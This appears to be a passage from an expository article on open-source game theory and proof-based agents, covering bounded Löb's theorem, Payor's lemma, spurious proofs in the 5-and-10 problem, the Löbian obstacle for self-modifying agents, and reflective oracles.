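An agent's success therefore depends on which opponents exist. Barasz and colleagues argue that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one might expect to meet, such as unconditional programs and programs that respond to predictions, since nobody is likely to build a TrollBot except to make a point. This seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about which opponents are likely to exist, and they do not formalize it.

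### Proofs of limited length

Nobody can run FairBot as defined, because no algorithm decides in general whether PA proves a sentence. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version that stops searching at proofs of k characters:

```python
def play(me, opponent):
    if proof_exists(k, "opponent cooperates with me"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly here, since it could deliver a proof that is too long for the search to find. Critch (2016) proved a version that keeps track of length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k characters". Suppose a suitable extension of PA proves

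□ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k above some k₁.

Then there is a k₂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k₂. The result still holds if the assumption covers only proofs of length f(k), where f is an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds some fixed multiple of log k.

Now let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". DUPOC's code makes the assumption true, so two copies cooperate when k is large enough. The proof fits within the limit k because one fixed proof covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters.

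Few people expect this. At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and DUPOC would defect. The most common reason was that the program would have to prove that it proves that it proves, and so on, which no finite proof could do.

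For large k, two copies of the mirror program CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other. This follows from the bounded theorem when p(k) is "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". The copies defect even though CUPOD seems the nicer of the two programs, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates and it cooperates whenever it can't prove anything. Only a CUPOD with a very small k reliably cooperates. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit in ten characters.

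DUPOC cooperates with its copies and with any other opponent that follows a principle Critch calls G-fairness, which roughly means always cooperating with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. If an opponent's code is too tangled for DUPOC to prove that it will cooperate, DUPOC defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Mutual cooperation can remain likely even with some uncertainty. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When two copies of this variant play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or 0.9 if q is 0.95.

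A more practical objection is that searching through proofs in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But this works only if the programmers have already done the reasoning and written their programs to fit it, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and tolerance for different implementations. They leave it as an open challenge to write DUPOC with the search heuristics of existing proof software and get two such programs to cooperate on an ordinary computer, which they expect to be possible.

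### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to get cooperation without Löb's theorem. His lemma is that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. Critch gives a reading of it in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and call the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma then concerns a group that cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. PA proves each of the following:

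1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x), from 4. The group is verifiably trustworthy.
6. x, from 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

The proof doesn't use a self-referential sentence like L in Löb's proof. Writing the agents still requires self-reference, because each one's code mentions a group that includes that agent. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch applies the lemma to three agents with different proof systems and counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an approach that first proves Löb's theorem.

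In the comments on that post, Payor considers an agent A that cooperates with B exactly when □(□A → B), meaning A can prove that B cooperates if A provably does. Such an agent cooperates only if B provably cooperates. Another reader worried that A would also cooperate if it could prove that there is no proof that A cooperates, since the conditional would then be true whatever B does. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can never prove this. LessWrong's wiki page *Payor's Lemma* adds that the lemma may extend to agents that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem fails.

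### Machine-checked results

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they left the question open. They pointed out that the obvious argument, that the programs are mirror images, may fail because the proof checker inside both programs might not treat the letters C and D alike.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture by building a proof system in which C and D are interchangeable. They add two constants to PA, one for each action, with an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The axiom doesn't specify which is which, so swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

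DUPOC(k) looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and CUPOD(k) looks for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects. Each statement is the other with the actions swapped, so the searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail for every k, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates by default.

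Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. More than half of the lines prove a single fact that the bounded Löb theorem needs, namely that the system can verify its own proofs using proofs of reasonable length. Critch had assumed a stronger form of this fact.

The work also uncovered an error by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. But a proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, since its "if" part would be false, and this would cause the program to defect. As a result, for large k it defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

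Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of them. The other nine depend on how many symbols a system needs to prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can always prove this by checking every candidate, but that takes an enormous proof, and nobody knows whether about n symbols would be enough.

This question also affects PrudentBot. Suppose PrudentBot(k) uses the limit k for both of its checks and meets a copy. The copy defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot has to prove within k symbols that this search fails. Any contradiction would yield a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot must in effect prove that there are no short contradictions. If such a proof fits within the limit, the two PrudentBots cooperate, and otherwise both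 defect. The unbounded version avoids this difficulty by using the stronger system PA+1, but in the bounded version a stronger system cannot replace a larger limit.

Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for bounded agents. For PrudentBot with a single limit, that is now an open question. A version with a much larger limit for the second check might still work, and the result of Duclaux and colleagues doesn't rule it out.

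### Seeing only part of the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues also studied which programs would spread in a population where the more successful ones become more common. They used the same payoffs as here and eight programs: DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot, DefectBot and four that simulate their opponents. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot. But when they added one program that cooperates with every program except DUPOC and another that cooperates with every program except CUPOD, the figure fell to 97.5%. For these outcomes they assumed that the short proofs in the open question don't exist.

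They then limited what the programs could see. Instead of its opponent's code, each program received a signal in the form of a probability distribution over the eight programs. It cooperated if the signal gave a total probability of at least α, its "caution", to the programs it would have cooperated with. Transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, from 0 (the signal is useless) to 1 (it identifies the opponent). Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits.

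With caution at 0.8 and signals that reflect how programs behave, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. With signals that reflect similarity of code instead, the threshold is 0.57. More cautious programs generally need more transparency to cooperate, and at caution 1 they need full transparency. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs chosen. The single threshold also depends on the assumption that short proofs don't exist. If they do, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

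## Agents that reason about their own choices and successors

FairBot searches for proofs about its opponent. An agent can also choose its own action by proving what each option would lead to and taking the best one. This goes wrong even without an opponent, because the agent can prove things about its decision before making it.

### The 5-and-10 problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. In one example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The survey describes this choice with two programs. The world program U returns the value of whichever bill the agent program A takes. Quining lets each program refer to the other's code.

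```python
def U():
    return A()

def A():
    for x, y in [(5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 5)]:
        if proof_exists(k, f"(A() = 5 → U() = {x}) and (A() = 10 → U() = {y})"):
            return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes $5 only if it finds a proof that $5 pays more. You would expect no such proof to exist, but if the limit k is large enough, one does. Let S be the sentence "if A takes $5 then U returns 5, and if A takes $10 then U returns 0". PA proves each of the following:

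1. □S → A takes $5, from A's code.
2. A takes $5 → U returns 5, from U's code.
3. A takes $5 → (A takes $10 → U returns 0). A takes only one bill, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
4. A takes $5 → S, from 2 and 3.
5. □S → S, from 1 and 4.
6. S, from 5 by Löb's theorem.

(Strictly, □ has to mean "has a proof short enough for A to find", and the bounded version of Löb's theorem covers that case.)

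So the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5. S is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. The mistake is to treat "if A takes $10 then U returns 0" as a forecast of what taking the $10 would bring. The proof of S is a spurious proof, which is a valid proof about an action's consequences that exists only because the agent will not take that action. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no error.

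Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since their agent treats the two bills differently. A fairer agent would search for proofs of what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and would take the $10 because the ordinary proof is very short. But this protection is fragile. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) imagines adding a long calculation to the part of the world program that pays 10. The ordinary proof must then include the calculation but the spurious one need not, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

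Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem, also gives an example in which the agent receives a proof from another program and checks it before acting. The other program looks for a proof that the $5 option is best and, by the same Löbian argument, finds one. The proof passes the check, and the agent takes the $5. Whatever selects the arguments can therefore still control the choice of an agent that accepts only valid ones.

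The search order matters because the agent must know that it would find the spurious proof before the ordinary one. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that know this order and can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first one that PA proves the action would yield. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tries first for each action. For example, an agent that first tries 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill takes the $5 bill.

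### Playing chicken and other repairs

The best-known repair is a rule that Vladimir Nesov proposed and Slepnev (2011) published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether there is any action that PA proves the agent won't take. If there is, the agent immediately takes that action. Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe".

A sound system can't prove that the agent won't take an action if the proof would cause the agent to take it. So PA can't prove that the agent leaves the $10. PA does prove, from U's code, that taking the $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it could combine the two results to prove that the agent leaves the $10, which is impossible. PA therefore proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes the $10.

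The same agent does well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor always puts $1,000 in one box and puts $1,000,000 in a second only if it expects the agent to leave the first behind. In Slepnev's program, the prediction is another call to the agent's code. The agent proves that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the second. The reason for defining choice through proofs about one's own output, despite the trouble this causes, is that the aim, as Benson-Tilsen explains, is an agent that can recognise copies of itself by deduction. For the two bills alone, it would be enough to swap in programs that act differently and see what they earn.

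In Benson-Tilsen's model, the only search order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest possible payoff for every action, which amounts to playing chicken. He still finds this rule unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version, taking any action that has probability 0, may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

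Playing chicken can also mislead an agent about what its actions would achieve. Suppose a safe action yields utility 5, and a risky one yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. No such proof exists, so the risky action would yield 10. But a Löbian argument shows that PA proves "if the agent takes the risky action, then PA proves that it won't". As far as PA can establish, the agent would take the risky action only because of the chicken rule. The agent therefore expects 0 from the risky action and takes the safe one.

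A sensible agent should never be quite sure what it will do, because real hardware can fail, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty does not necessarily solve the problem. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and could take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would then be insane, so it always goes left.

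Another option is to make the agent take every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. This often works, but the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying to be a security guard, and an interviewer who is very good at judging character or can read the applicant's source code. The applicant may get away with a single, unpredictable theft, but a policy of stealing would lose them the job.

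A third approach is to stop comparing actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, considers an agent that takes an action once it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal. Because the agent does take that action, the "if" part of the conditional is true and the proof can't be spurious. But the problem can still affect realistic agents, even though they can rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. It returns when an agent has a fallback option that it gives up only for something provably better. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can prove that the fallback yields $1 and take the $5 instead.

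### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study whether an agent with a fixed goal can approve a successor that shares its design. They say that agents "tile" if they approve successors with the same design and goals, generation after generation, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Let G be the goal and T the agent's axiom system. The agent takes an action a only if T proves a → G, where a stands for "the agent takes action a". One possible action is to build a successor, B, which has the same goal, the same axioms and the same rule. To approve B, the agent would like to argue as follows:

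1. If B takes an action b, then T proves b → G, from B's code.
2. Whatever T proves is true, so b → G.
3. B takes b, so G.

Step 2 fails because it requires T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b → G. The agent could therefore approve B only if it could already prove that all these actions achieve the goal, which would make B's own checks pointless. This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could instead predict exactly what B will do and check those actions itself, but an agent that can do this has little reason to build B.

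The argument does work if the successor uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be PA, and let each system Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the sentence "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. (T₁ is stronger than PA+1, which adds this sentence only for φ = ⊥.) An agent that uses T₃ can trust a successor that uses T₂, which can trust one that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T₀. But the agent that uses T₀ can't approve another successor in this way. Starting at a higher level allows more generations, but still only finitely many, and each self-improvement leaves the agent able to prove less than before.

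One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's ways round this is an endless sequence of systems W₀, W₁, W₂, …, in which every system vouches for the next. In outline, Wₙ is PA plus the following axiom for every φ:

If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then (if Wₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

The diagonal lemma lets each system refer to the next. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory. If it is consistent, PA can verify the condition for any particular n by checking the numbers one by one, so generation n, which uses Wₙ, can trust generation n + 1. The condition is needed to keep the systems consistent. None of them can rule out a contradiction in ZFC at some enormous number, where the chain of trust would end.

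The drawback is that these systems prove false statements. Suppose the goal is for some generation to press a button, no matter when. Each generation leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later one will press it, and otherwise presses it. Generation n can argue in Wₙ that generation n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof in Wₙ₊₁ that a later generation will. Since Wₙ can rely on whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves, a later generation presses the button in either case. This argument proves that generation n can leave the button alone, so it does. Every other generation does the same, so nobody ever presses the button, and each generation's proof that a later one will press it has a false conclusion.

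This is the procrastination paradox. The argument doesn't use ZFC, so it applies to any infinite, computable sequence of systems in which each proves that whatever the next one proves is true. The paradox doesn't arise in a finite sequence such as T₃, T₂, T₁, T₀, because the last generation has no successor to rely on and presses the button.

Another construction, called parametric polymorphism, lets all generations use the same system. In simplified form, the system is PA with a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and the following axiom for every statement φ(κ):

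If κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the conclusion is about κ − 1 instead of κ. The axioms are also true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they require nothing, if κ is 1, they require only that the system's theorems are true when κ is 0, and so on.

Now suppose the goal is that nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps. The successor acts only if it has proved that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after it takes over. Its parent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 of those steps. If building the successor takes one safe step, the total is κ safe steps, which is what the parent had to prove. Every later generation can approve its own successor in the same way.

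This works for goals that can be split into finite stretches of time, such as avoiding an accident. The goal "somebody eventually presses the button" can't be split this way because it has no deadline. The parent can prove that its successor will achieve this goal if κ > 0, but it can't prove that κ > 0, so it has to press the button itself. The agents no longer procrastinate, but they also can't hand the button to a successor that would press it.

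### Reflective oracles

In all of these cases, the agent asks questions that have a definite yes or no answer. In Matching Pennies, two players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs with unlimited computing power can't both predict each other in this game, because whichever one predicted a loss would switch. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by using an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

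Their oracle, O, takes a program M and a probability p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M must be certain, or almost certain, to halt with output 0 or 1, and M may call the oracle itself. O is reflective if, for every such program,

- O(M, p) = 1 whenever M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and
- O(M, p) = 0 whenever M outputs 1 with probability less than p.

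If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Consider a program that asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than 0.5, M outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1 and q must be 1. If q is more than 0.5, M outputs 1 less than half the time, so q must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 0.5. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the borderline case where the oracle may randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle gives consistent answers about all such programs at once.

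An agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 does so more than half the time, and takes the action the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375. This is below one half, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

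When several of these agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they defect, even against exact copies of themselves, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Agents that use reflective oracles avoid spurious proofs because their designers supply a separate description of what would happen under each action. Demski and Garrabrant argue that most of the problem is already solved once the world has been divided into an agent and a gap where other agents could go. A reflective oracle lets an agent predict a world that contains other reasoners like itself, but doesn't give it a way to find itself in that world.

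No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, and the original existence proof gave no general way to construct one. Work published in 2016 found an oracle for two possible outputs that is limit-computable, meaning that some program produces a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, though nobody can tell how close a particular guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to any finite number of outputs.

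Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players who learn about each other by Bayesian updating need beliefs that give some probability to what the others actually do. But the others also choose best replies to their own beliefs, and it is hard to find a large class of strategies that contains its own best replies. The strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle form such a class, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. They also show that players can learn to play well in a computable game whose rules they don't know. Each player occasionally draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. For any margin ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1.

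### Relevance to trained systems

The Löbian obstacle worried Yudkowsky and Herreshoff because nobody could say, even for an idealised agent, what would make it rational to trust a successor. They denied that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI.

Critics doubted that real systems would ever need such proofs. A neural network doesn't choose its outputs by searching for theorems of PA, and a company that replaces one model with another relies on tests. Some critics doubted MIRI's approach as a whole. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tells MIRI's leaders that he often agrees with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt that MIRI's strategy is bad. He adds that he doesn't really know what MIRI is doing or why.

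Demski and Garrabrant defend the models by arguing that they don't need to resemble anything one could run. They say they study the 5-and-10 problem because it shows that nobody understands what an agent is doing when it works out the consequences of an action it won't take, not because they expect intelligent machines to have trouble with it. People who know they will take the $10 may also have absurd ideas about what would happen otherwise ("I'd have to be blind!"), yet they still take it. Demski and Garrabrant concede that the features that make a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike what it is supposed to explain.

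That concession seems to matter more for the Löbian obstacle than for the 5-and-10 problem. A learning agent can get stuck in much the same way as the proof-based one without proving anything. If it wrongly rates an action as bad, it stops taking the action and never sees the evidence that would correct the rating. The Löbian obstacle depends more on proof. An agent that reasons with probabilities can expect its successor to do well without being certain that all the successor's conclusions are true, although it still needs good grounds for that expectation.

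Demski has given up the Löbian approach to tiling and now looks for probabilistic results, as in *Understanding Trust* (2025). He still expects Löb-like reasoning to matter for cooperation, where each agent bases its decision on what it can establish about the other's decision.
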